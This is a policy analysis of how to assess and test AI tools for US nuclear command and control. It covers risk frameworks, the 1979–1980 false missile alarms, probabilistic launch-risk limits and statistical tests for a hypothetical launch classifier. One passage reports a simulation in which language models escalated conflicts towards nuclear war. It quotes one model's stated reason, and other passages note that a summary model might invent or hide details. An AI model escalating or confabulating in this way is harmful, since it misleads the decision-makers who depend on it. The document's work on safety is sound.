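Lin lists six conditions that each make a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise less risky: the stakes are low, commercial firms are pursuing something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a clear truth to compare it with, the rest of the system works without the AI, and some independent mechanism can limit the worst consequences of a failure. He argues that these conditions cannot be combined into one score because they measure different things. He advises policymakers to look at how many are present, since an application makes more sense when it meets more of them.

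That advice comes close to the scoring he rules out, since counting treats every condition as equal. The list works better as a set of questions than as a tally, because a tool could meet five of the conditions and fail only on the stakes. The summary model meets the commercial condition better than almost any other military software, but that doesn't help a leader who has just read a detail it invented.

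In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a report for the European Leadership Network, Saltini (2023) separates the risks of the model itself from the risks of where it is used. The model's risks depend on how well people can understand it, how general and capable it is, how it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is, including how vulnerable it is to cyberattack and how well people can steer it. In Saltini's account, capability is partly a danger because more powerful models bring new risks and are harder to understand. The report sorts the risks of where AI is used into four levels of impact. Monitoring equipment, choosing communication paths and training have low impact. Sensor analysis, cyber defence and logistics have moderate impact. Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying targets and spotting preparations for a launch have high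 impact. Autonomous retaliation, which the proposed US ban on AI launch decisions would cover, has very high impact. The report also distinguishes three degrees of autonomy, from automating a single task to full independence.

Her scheme is the most detailed of those published, but it has no weights, and a tool's rating depends heavily on how the tool is labelled. The launch classifier is rated moderate if it is labelled "sensor data analysis". Yet it is one step from the commander's judgement on whether an attack is in progress, which looks at least as serious as spotting preparations for one. Saltini's 2025 brief improves the assessment by adding backups and including systems adjacent to NC3. It also proposes a threshold that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences, but doesn't specify how sure anyone has to be that a system meets it.

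According to FAS's policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, AI that models how warheads age is largely internal to the Department of Energy and carries less operational risk than AI for early warning and decision support. Early warning and decision support need stricter oversight because they involve quick judgements with very large consequences. The memo adds that even the warhead model could leak technical data about nuclear weapons if its security is poor. The warhead model therefore has a low risk of escalation but a high risk of giving away secrets. The inventory should record these two risks separately, because a single ranking would hide the difference.

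The government's own scheme was coarser. The 2024 framework that accompanied the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* identified two categories, prohibited and "high-impact" uses. According to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), NSPM-11 replaced that memorandum, so it is safer to treat the categories as a precedent than as a current rule.

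These schemes fit together if each serves a different purpose. The worst plausible result of an error and the time available to catch it should determine the risk level. Lin's other conditions and Saltini's technical ones then determine what evidence the office requesting the tool must produce. A backup can lower the level only after someone has shown that it doesn't share the tool's weaknesses. The checklist doesn't rank anything, since its questions are open-ended and no answer counts as a fail, but it helps people notice what they forgot to list.

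### How other states react

An AI tool can make war more likely even if it works perfectly. Nuclear deterrence depends largely on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a first attack and could be used to retaliate. Missile submarines, the main example, survive by hiding. Lin and Shanahan both describe how, if AI combined with better sensors can find these submarines, the side that can see them might be tempted to strike first, and the side that owns them might be afraid to wait.

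These fears appear in several countries. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and other advances threaten American submarines and argued for missiles on road-mobile launchers as insurance. They also cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who described growing Chinese and Russian concern about technology for tracking such launchers. A state with these worries can build more missiles, move them around, or adopt a launch-on-warning posture, in which it fires before incoming warheads land. Launch-on-warning also endangers the state that caused the worry, because a false alarm becomes more likely to lead to a launch against it.

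It is uncertain how much AI has contributed to changes in nuclear posture. Nearly all nuclear states are modernising their arsenals, and the United States says that China may be moving towards launch on warning. But Su and colleagues note that AI has not yet been directly associated with the early-warning systems that launch on warning needs. The link between AI and changes in posture is mostly a forecast, though a plausible one. Shanahan thinks the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command could also be destabilising.

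The inventory therefore needs another field for which of another state's forces the tool could threaten, or appear to threaten, and what that state would probably do. Intelligence analysts would have to fill it in, because software testers can't. Each entry should also record the nuclear posture it assumes. Lin points out that missiles in silos create pressure to launch on warning, and that a state without them would run less risk from a mistaken warning. A launch classifier with a given error rate is more dangerous in a country that might fire within minutes than in one that would wait. A change of doctrine should therefore trigger a review of the entry, even if the software hasn't changed.

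### Four uses, sorted

The table applies this method to the two invented systems and to two more ordinary ones. Low means an error would mainly waste money or reduce readiness, and people would have days or weeks to find it. Medium means an error could interrupt something essential, but a tested fallback exists. High means an error could change, within minutes, what leaders believe about an attack.

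| Use | Worst believable result of an error | Time to catch it | Is there a truth to check against? | Likely reaction abroad | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance prediction | Equipment fails earlier than expected | Weeks | Yes, by inspecting the part | Little | Low |
| Message routing | An order arrives late or not at all | Seconds | Yes, the message arrives or it doesn't | Little | Medium |
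| Launch classifier | A false attack reported, or a real one dismissed | Two minutes | For ordinary launches, but not for a large attack | Some, if others doubt its reliability | High |
| Summary model | Leaders act on something false | One minute | Only partly | Some, if others think AI is advising the President | High |

Lin gives maintenance prediction as an example of a good place to gain experience with AI, and the low risk level seems right as long as crews keep some backup equipment on the old replacement schedule. A program that wrongly predicts that a radio component will last another year will make the same mistake for every radio of that type, including the spares.

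Message routing is harder to classify. Saltini puts the choice of communication paths at the lowest level of impact, which is fair in peacetime. But the proposed programs act without an operator, and an enemy is most likely to jam communications when the message is a presidential order, when nobody could review the program's choice in time. Still, engineers can test the program millions of times against a clear standard, telecoms firms have long experience with similar software, and the military can keep sending the order over several links at once. Message routing is medium risk only while those duplicate links remain. If a budget office later removes them because the new program is so efficient, the risk becomes high.

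The launch classifier's entry should note that it cannot detect false input, and that analysts must have some other way to judge whether an attack makes sense. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer, which produced a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape contains just what the sensors would report. Only someone looking beyond the data could tell the difference. The classifier has a narrower job and reads one kind of sensor, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

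The entry for the summary model forbids recommendations, and some evidence supports this limit. Saltini's 2025 brief describes a simulation in which five language models tended to escalate conflicts. One model's stated reason for a move towards nuclear war was "I just want to have peace in the world". The models had no special training for the task, so the result doesn't predict how a carefully adapted model would behave. The line between summarising and recommending is also blurry in practice. A summary which says that the tracks are "consistent with a disarming strike" leaves the reader few choices even though it makes no recommendation.

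### A moratorium or case-by-case approval

Saltini's 2023 report urges China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to keep the most advanced deep-learning models, above all large language models, out of the highest-risk parts of NC3, because these models confabulate and nobody can reliably trace how they reach an answer. Saltini also fears that states will install systems they haven't verified because they expect their rivals to do the same. This is the best argument for a moratorium, since approving tools one at a time does nothing to reduce the pressure on officials, who will hear each time that the other side already has the tool.

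Proposals differ on how much to stop and for how long. The 2023 report would keep the halt until the models are entirely interpretable and their technical risks solved. The online summary of Saltini's report would keep it only until states have agreed on a comprehensive risk framework. In a separate article, Saltini wants to keep all neural networks out of critical NC3 systems until the technology is fully explainable, which would bar the launch classifier as well as the summary model. Requiring full interpretability or explainability could amount to a permanent ban, while a halt that lasts only until states agree on a framework could end in a few years with the models as opaque as before.

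Saltini has since made the strongest case against such bans. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that excluding certain types of frontier AI creates "a false sense of security". A state could obey the ban and still run a dangerous mixture of old software and tired operators, and new kinds of AI would fall outside the ban's wording. They would judge the whole configuration by the risk of an accidental launch and set a numerical limit on that risk. Former US official Chris McGuire objects for a different reason in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI recommended restrictions on AI for decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is commonly paraphrased as "no AI in NC3", which McGuire calls "profoundly wrong" because he thinks AI has to be present throughout the system. That is a good objection to a ban on all AI, but a weaker one to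 a halt confined to a few high-risk uses.

Case-by-case approval has its own weakness, because it needs a procedure and people able to say no. The Pentagon's general assessment method is not due until June 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) states that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems although frameworks for managing the consequences are not yet under way. Until those frameworks exist, case-by-case approval may in practice mean approving every proposed use.

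An international moratorium looks unlikely soon. Lin considers any such agreement unverifiable, because the satellites that count silos cannot see what code a computer is running, and a state could easily disguise the code from inspectors. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that year ended without consensus. It still suggests that nuclear states might find it easier to agree on AI than on other issues.

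A state can still pause on its own, which requires no verification and, for a tool like the summary model, gives up very little. A US framework should probably refuse by default any general-purpose model whose output reaches nuclear decision-makers faster than they can check it, and judge everything else case by case. The summary model would then stay out of the warning conference until its sponsors could show that an officer given one minute catches its mistakes. The launch classifier would go forward for assessment because it has a single task and testers can count its errors, and the fixed-rule software would keep running beside it.

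## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Testers can count the launch classifier's mistakes, but an official can't decide from the count alone whether to approve it. Somebody has to set a limit on mistakes before testing begins. Otherwise the people who have already paid for the software will be tempted to choose a limit that it meets.

The classifier needs separate limits on false alarms and missed attacks, because switching it off would meet a limit on false alarms alone. In the communications network, the equivalent of a missed attack is a genuine order that never arrives.

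Limits on false alarms also need different units from limits on missed attacks and blocked orders. Harmless events happen all the time, so a limit on false alarms can be a number per year. Nobody knows how often attacks will come, so a limit on missed attacks has to be a share of attacks, such as 1 in 100. Similarly, a limit on blocked orders has to be a share of the orders sent.

A country should set each limit according to its forces. If its submarines would survive a first strike, it could still retaliate after a missed attack, though with fewer options, while a false alarm could start an unintended war. Such a country should probably accept a few more misses from its warning software in exchange for fewer false alarms. For message routing, the main danger is instead that a real order gets lost, because crews already check codes to catch false ones.

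### A proposed ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan have made the most specific public proposal. They start from the goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use and suggest making it measurable, for example by keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year.

This approach to acceptable risk borrows its method from civil nuclear power. US regulators used to prescribe safety features for reactors, including several layers of backup, without estimating how likely particular accidents were. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one fault and follows it forward, with a branch for each safeguard that might stop it. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory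 Commission's benchmark for a large release of radioactive material was a probability of less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year of reactor operation.

A benchmark like this leaves engineers free to choose how they meet it. The commission gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device. Saltini and Pan think the approach suits AI because new models will fail in ways that a fixed list of safeguards doesn't cover, and because nuclear states will build different systems.

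In their example, the first fault is an AI that hallucinates threat data. Backup systems correct the data on one branch of the tree, while on another, operators catch the error by checking the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, staff base strike recommendations on the false data. Multiplying the chances of failure along that path gives the risk from this fault, and adding the risks from all possible first faults gives the total. If the total is over the limit, the state has to remove some of the riskier uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

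Saltini and Pan offer the figure as an example and do not derive it. It is ten times as strict as the benchmark for a single reactor, and the gap is much wider if the figure applies to a whole country. With roughly 90 reactors, the United States could have a large release about once in 11,000 years and still meet the reactor benchmark, while the launch figure would allow one accident in 10 million years. Saltini and Pan accept that even this may be too much risk for humanity.

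A framework must still specify whether the proposed limit applies to each nuclear state or to all of them together, and what counts as an accidental launch. Saltini and Pan's event tree includes a strike that leaders order because of false data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires an analysis of "inadvertent launch", but defines this as the unintentional launch or release of a weapon. Like other surety rules, the manual appears to leave out a strike ordered on a false warning, so a framework needs a wider definition.

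### What warhead designers learned

The people who set safety limits for nuclear warheads also had trouble with units. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an early Pentagon study which assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a maximum annual probability of an accidental explosion of 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were using figures that nobody could compare. Some were the probability of an explosion once an accident had happened, while others included the probability of the accident itself. It was also often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, or a year or a lifetime.

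In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, required that the chance of faulty components causing a premature nuclear detonation not exceed 1 in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or 1 in a million for each accident. The 2021 text of the Pentagon manual keeps both limits. It also allows a much higher risk, 1 in 10,000, between a warhead's launch and its final arming signal, which is a precedent for limits that change with the situation.

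These criteria make Saltini and Pan's figure look less arbitrary. For a stockpile of roughly 4,000 warheads that each last roughly 30 years, 1 in a billion per warhead lifetime is about 1 in 7.5 million per year for the whole stockpile. A limit of 1 in 10 million for a mistaken launch would therefore be about as strict as the Pentagon's existing limit for a warhead going off by itself in normal conditions.

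According to Weaver, an engineer at Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, his predecessors concluded that there were far too few accidents on record to show that a warhead met the limit. When they tested the existing hardware in fires, circuit boards melted and wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched. So they changed the design to make its behaviour easier to predict. A "strong link" is a switch that lets the arming signal through only after it receives a complex pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails in a fire before the protective barriers do.

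The designers could then multiply the failure probabilities of separate safeguards. If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both fail together 1 time in a million, and a third such safeguard makes it 1 in a billion. Weaver stresses that this works only if the safeguards are independent, which is harder to achieve in more complex systems.

In 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them. Only a low-voltage switch prevented a detonation, and short circuits had set switches of that type to the wrong position on other flights. Multiplying the failure rates of the four mechanisms would have given a very low estimate of the risk, because that calculation assumes that the mechanisms fail independently.

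Much of this applies to warning software, with two exceptions. A warhead has a safe state, because a bomb that can no longer explode is harmless to its owner, but a warning system that goes silent may be missing an attack. Engineers also know the temperature at which a weak link melts, whereas no one can give a similar physical reason why a trained classifier will reject an unusual reflection. However, Weaver suggests that parts of the command system could fail safe more often, as long as this doesn't interfere with legitimate messages.

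### The false alarms on record

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) is the fullest official account of the US alarms of 1979 and 1980. In the first serious one, on 3 October 1979, a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and registered it as a missile launched from a submarine. The Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, at four in the morning. He wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

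On 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on the explanation Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. A simulated attack had got into the live warning computer. Other command posts also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no attack, and officers noticed the inconsistency within a minute. An emergency conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Air defence fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, but Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

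NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that the official investigation had failed to reproduce the exact fault after four months of work. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although the usual explanation is a misloaded training tape.

The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June the chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s at random. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, saw two missiles on its display and then more 18 seconds later. It ordered crews to start their engines. Hart and Goldwater found that officers recognised the error within minutes, because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts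 were seeing different things.

The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) also reports a six-second episode on 28 May. It says that engineers changed the software after 3 June to recognise a repeat, but that the change did not immediately catch the one on 6 June.

In November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors worked correctly and the error arose later in the system. Officers caught it because they could see the sensor data separately, which they couldn't do if every screen in the warning centre showed only the launch classifier's output. In June 1980 the displays also disagreed with one another, which suggested an error. The summary model, a language model that turns the displays into one coherent page, might well have hidden that disagreement.

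A Soviet alarm in September 1983 is closer to the kind of mistake a classifier would make. In the usual account, sunlight reflecting off high clouds led a satellite system to report five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm before ground radars could show whether missiles were coming. This account relies mostly on what Petrov said years later, so it is much weaker evidence than the American documents.

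These cases are weak evidence of how often false alarms happen. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Only four led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, and one of those followed a real launch with an unusual track, during Soviet troop training. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the congressional audit office, GAO, counts five because it includes the one on 6 June. The highest-level conference, which brings in the President, had never met. Four or five threat assessment conferences in 18 months is about three a year, but the period is short and the causes were very different.

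The data on equipment faults are worse. Before June 1980, nobody kept a list of incidents in which a computer or communications device sent false information, and NORAD's estimate of two or three such incidents a year came from memory. Engineers then fixed the known problems, but GAO testified in September 1985 that false events had not stopped, according to the summary of its *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. There is no record of missed attacks because nobody has launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States.

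### Working through the launch classifier

If the sensors register 10,000 harmless events a year and the launch classifier wrongly labels 1 in 10,000 of them as a launch, it will produce one false alarm a year on average. These figures are invented, but the number of events is not unreasonable. In the first half of 1980, the US held 2,159 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors.

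If the classifier raises one false alarm a year and a radar program wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of them, both systems will report the same false attack once in 100 years on average, provided their errors are unrelated.

But suppose the same contractor trained both on the same simulated attacks, and 10% of the classifier's errors also fool the radar program. The radar program would then confirm that 10% of false alarms, plus 1% of the other 90%, for a total of 10.9%. A double false alarm would happen about once every nine years. Making the radar program ten times as accurate on the other errors would only lengthen the interval to about ten years. The money would be better spent on finding out what the two systems have in common.

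Requiring both systems to agree also means missing more real attacks. If the classifier misses 1 real attack in 100 and the radar program misses 1 in 50, and the misses are unrelated, the pair will fail to confirm about 3 attacks in 100. Treating either system's report as an alarm would cut the misses to 1 in 5,000. But if the radar program wrongly flags 1 in 100 of all harmless events, there would be about 101 false alarms a year. A framework therefore has to set the limits on missed attacks and false alarms together.

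The President would want to know something else, which is how likely it is that a double alarm is real. That depends on how common attacks are to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two. If both sensors almost always detect a real attack, it comes to:

chance that the alarm is real = *p* ÷ (*p* + *f*)

Here *p* is the chance that a given event is a real attack, and *f* is the chance that a harmless event sets off both sensors. If *p* is 1 in 100 million and there are 10,000 events a year, we would expect one attack every 10,000 years. If the sensors have false alarm rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 and their errors are independent, *f* is 1 in a million. False double alarms are then 100 times as common as real ones, so about 1% of double alarms are real. If the sensors share 10% of their errors, *f* rises to about 1 in 92,000, and only about 0.1% of double alarms are real.

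| | Sensors independent | Sensors share 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Double false alarm | Once in 100 years | Once in about 9 years |
| Chance that a double alarm is real, in a calm period (*p* = 1 in 100 million) | About 1% | About 0.1% |
| Chance that a double alarm is real, in a crisis (*p* = 1 in 1 million) | About 50% | About 8% |

Two sensors that are each right nearly all the time can therefore both report an attack that is almost certainly not happening. The officers in 1979 seem to have reasoned this way without the formula. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that there was some scepticism about the warning from the start because tensions with the Soviet Union were low.

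An attack is more likely in a crisis, so the same warning is more likely to be real. The last row of the table assumes that an attack is 100 times as likely. If the sensors' errors are independent, a double alarm is then as likely to be real as false. If the sensors share errors, a double alarm is still false more than nine times out of ten, but people who believed the sensors were independent would think the odds were even.

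Waiting gives other sensors time to report, which can make it clearer whether an attack is real. Suppose a third system, independent of the others and also wrong 1 time in 100, reports a few minutes later. In the calm case with independent sensors, its agreement would raise the chance of a real attack from 1% to about 50%. If it detected nothing, that would be strong evidence that there was no attack. Delay in responding can also calm a crisis, according to one panellist at a roundtable summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

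The example also shows how reliable people must be to keep the chance of a mistaken launch below Saltini and Pan's limit of 1 in 10 million per year. If a double false alarm occurs once in 100 years, the analysts, the NORAD commander, the conference and the President can together let it lead to a launch no more than 1 time in 100,000. If the sensors share errors, these people can let that happen no more than about 1 time in a million.

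### Objections to a numerical limit

One objection is that nobody can verify numbers this small. None of the 147 threat evaluations of 1979 and 1980 ended in a launch. Even if each had been as hard as a double false alarm, which most were not, we could conclude from that record, with 95% confidence, only that people fail less than about 2% of the time. The limit in the example requires a failure rate of 0.001%. Shanahan, who doubts that any simulation can capture the whole system in a crisis, thinks there may be no better case for applying the precautionary principle.

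Saltini and Pan partly concede this. They say countries may find they can't confidently calculate the risk, but that trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is true, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide about the launch classifier this year.

A limit on the risk of a mistaken launch can be useful even if nobody can prove that the system meets it. Estimates of how a change affects the risk are more reliable than estimates of the total. Nobody knows the true risk of a mistaken launch, but going from no shared errors to 10% makes double false alarms about 11 times as frequent, whatever the chance that people then stop them. Officials can also work backwards from the launch limit to set pass marks for things that testers can measure or at least estimate, such as false alarms per year, the share of simulated attacks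 that the classifier misses, and the share of its errors that also fool the radar program. The launch limit would remain a planning target, and nobody would claim to have shown that the system meets it.

The Pentagon has also been flexible about whether risk must be quantified. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) names probabilistic risk assessment as one of three techniques. The newer manual replaces it on the list with a "special safety assessment", a limited study of one specific incident or issue. The manual still says that analysts usually base an inadvertent launch analysis on fault trees or probabilistic risk assessment, but that the result "may or may not be quantitative".

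A precise figure could also create false confidence. Weaver quotes a military statement from the 1960s that the chances of an accidental nuclear explosion were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely", when the hardware was much less safe than people thought. Official bodies also disagreed about how serious the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, while GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

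Event trees are especially prone to underestimating risk because they include only the faults that somebody thought of. An analyst in 1978 might have listed solar reflections and falling rockets, but is unlikely to have listed a chip that turned zeros into 2s. Analysts should therefore treat a tree's total as a minimum, add an allowance for causes that nobody has listed, and compare the result with the historical record. If a tree predicts one serious false alarm in 1,000 years, but the United States had at least three in nine months, the tree is probably wrong.

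The hardest objection to answer is that a person's reliability, unlike a switch's, can depend on what the rest of the system reports. An analyst who sees two screens agree will probably check less carefully. Frequent false alarms also change how people respond to them. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of a "complacency" about handling false alarms that disturbed him, in a remark quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists.

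People can also add risk while trying to reduce it. On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. This automatically triggered other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater also noticed an air of confusion after officers had identified the error. They asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack if false data had come just before it. An event tree with a single branch marked "operators catch the error" would leave out both the extra preparations and the confusion.

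Saltini and Pan accept that their method is weak on human and organisational factors. Civil regulators have the same difficulty, which is one reason they still require layers of backup as well as risk calculations. An NC3 framework should require both. It can keep the rule that a person must act before any launch and, as Hart and Goldwater recommended, keep the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who would respond to it. The risk calculation should use the probability that analysts catch an error when both sensors have already agreed, estimated from trials with real operators. Until someone has run those trials, it is safest to assume that analysts catch very few such errors.

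## Testing the AI component by itself

A component test runs the AI without analysts or other warning systems and compares its output with a written requirement. It provides the error rates that any risk estimate depends on, and it finds faults while they are still cheap to fix. Separate tests are needed to show how people will use the output and whether an attacker could corrupt it.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, sets out a general method. Developers collect evidence for one main claim, that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk while it operates "within its defined scope". They also choose which risk assessment techniques to use. That makes sense for a department that buys everything from chatbots to drones, but an NC3 framework should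 specify the tests, because developers who choose their own can pick easy ones.

### Writing the requirement first

The launch classifier might be required to label no more than 1 in 10,000 harmless events as launches, miss no more than 1 in 100 launches, and answer within five seconds, even with one satellite out of action.

The limit on misses should apply separately to each type of missile and each viewing condition. If submarine-launched missiles make up 1 in 100 of the test launches, a classifier could miss every one of them and still meet an overall limit of 1 in 100.

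Operating conditions are harder to write down than limits. An office that buys image-recognition software for drones can ask pilots what they see on a typical mission. But nobody has seen a warning centre during a large nuclear attack, so the people writing the requirement have to imagine one, probably with hundreds of launches at once, some satellites gone and nuclear explosions adding their own heat. If they describe only peacetime, the classifier could pass without being tested for an attack.

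### Test data when there has been no attack

The testers have recordings of missile tests, space launches and harmless events, as well as simulated attacks. They should set aside the test data before training starts and keep it from the contractor. They should keep all recordings of a launch in the same set rather than divide the recordings at random. Two satellites may have recorded the same rocket, and if one recording is used for training and the other for testing, the classifier will be tested on a launch it was trained on.

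Kapusta and colleagues warn that testers may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect. For most military AI, testers could collect more with extra time and money, for example by having a unit fly more sorties over different terrain. They cannot get recordings of a real nuclear attack this way.

Simulation can fill gaps in the real data, but an engineer has to assume how bright a new missile's exhaust will be and how an adversary would time its launches. If the same assumptions shape both the training data and the test data, a high score mainly shows that the classifier has learnt the engineer's idea of an attack.

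If every harmless event in the training data is a real recording and every attack is simulated, the classifier can get a perfect score by detecting traces of the simulator, such as noise that is too regular. It might then label a real attack harmless because a real attack has no such traces. Testers can check for these traces by training a second program to tell simulated launches from recorded ones. If it succeeds, the simulator leaves a trace. Simulating harmless events as well reduces the problem, since the trace then appears under both labels.

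Secrecy makes these mistakes harder to catch. Outsiders can find errors in a published civilian test, but only a few people with clearances will see an NC3 test, and some of them may work for the contractor. A framework should therefore give a second cleared team access to the data and the simulator.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes in *n* trials. It may simply have been lucky. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

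(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error. For 1 in a million, it takes about 3 million.

If the sensors register 10,000 harmless events a year, as in the earlier example, 30,000 trials would require three years of recordings without a false alarm, and three million would require 300 years. Testing against the limit of 1 in 100 on missed launches takes only 300 trials without a miss for each combination of missile and viewing condition, so 20 combinations would take 6,000.

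Each mistake makes the test longer:

| Mistakes in the test | 95% upper bound | Trials needed for 1 in 10,000 | Trials needed for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 30,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 63,000 | 6.3 million |

Testers have to set the number of trials in advance, because otherwise they could keep adding trials until the result looked good. If the contractor corrects the classifier after a mistake, the testers have to restart the count from zero on new data.

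Good software can fail this test too. A classifier whose true error rate is half the limit would get through 30,000 trials without a mistake only about 22% of the time. Even one whose error rate is a tenth of the limit would fail about one time in four. Officials who don't want to reject good software need a longer test that allows a few mistakes.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and simulated trials rarely are. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 attack scenarios, each run 100 times with small changes in cloud and timing. A classifier that handles one run of a scenario correctly will probably handle most of the other 99. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the results within a scenario are. If *r* is 0.1, the 30,000 runs count as about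 2,750 independent ones, enough to show an error rate below about 1 in 900. If *r* is 1, they count as 300, enough to show only a rate below about 1 in 100.

This correction doesn't account for errors that every run shares. If the simulator models a new missile's exhaust incorrectly, all 30,000 runs will contain that error.

Testers can improve these tests somewhat. Running 3,000 scenarios ten times each, instead of 300 scenarios a hundred times each, would be equivalent to about 15,800 independent trials at the same *r* of 0.1. A second simulator, built by another team with no shared code, can expose mistakes in either one, although both teams may depend on the same few intelligence reports about a foreign missile. Testers can also run extra trials on borderline events, where the classifier is most likely to err, and then weight the results by how often such events occur in service. This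 can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but nobody knows the right weights for an attack.

The classifier can also run silently on live data, which adds about 10,000 real harmless events a year to the test data. These events help evaluators estimate how often it raises false alarms, but do almost nothing to show how often it misses attacks. Evaluators should therefore expect fairly good evidence on false alarms and much weaker evidence on misses, and the framework should prohibit averaging the two into one score.

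### Confidence scores and the option to abstain

The classifier's confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the events it scores at 90% turn out to be launches. Testers can check this by grouping events with similar scores and counting the launches in each group.

But a score that is calibrated in the test can be badly wrong in service. Test sets often contain about as many launches as harmless events, so that there are enough of both. Suppose that in such a test, 99 out of 100 events with a score of 99% are launches. In service there might be 200 launches a year and 10,000 harmless events, so harmless events are 50 times as common. The analyst would still see a score of 99%, but the odds of a launch would be 99 to 50, or about 66%. If the signal came from a patch of ocean where only 1 event in 100,000 is a launch, the same score would mean a chance of about 0.1%.

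It would be better for the classifier to report how many times more likely a launch is to produce the signal than a harmless event is, which is 99 in this example. Analysts could then combine that figure with a separate judgement of how likely a launch was before the signal appeared. Developers of ordinary military AI can correct their systems' scores over time because those systems often encounter real targets. Experience with routine launches can correct this classifier's scores for routine launches, but not its scores for an attack.

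The classifier should also have a third answer, "unsure", which passes the event to an analyst. Testers need to measure how much errors fall as the classifier answers "unsure" more often. If it does so for 2% of the year's 10,000 harmless events, analysts will review 200 extra events a year, or less than one a day.

In an attack, however, most of the signals might be unfamiliar. If the classifier abstained on 60% of 300 tracks, analysts would have to check 180. At two minutes per track, 40 analysts would need nine minutes, but the earlier 25-minute example allows only eight for detection and assessment. The requirement should therefore limit abstentions within each simulated attack as well as over the year.

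Trained classifiers can give high confidence scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data, so the test set should include cases where "unsure" is the right answer, such as a missile type missing from the training data or readings from a failing sensor.

### Conditions unlike the training data

Kapusta and colleagues write that AI algorithms are often surprisingly brittle and that small changes in an input may produce chaotic changes in the output.

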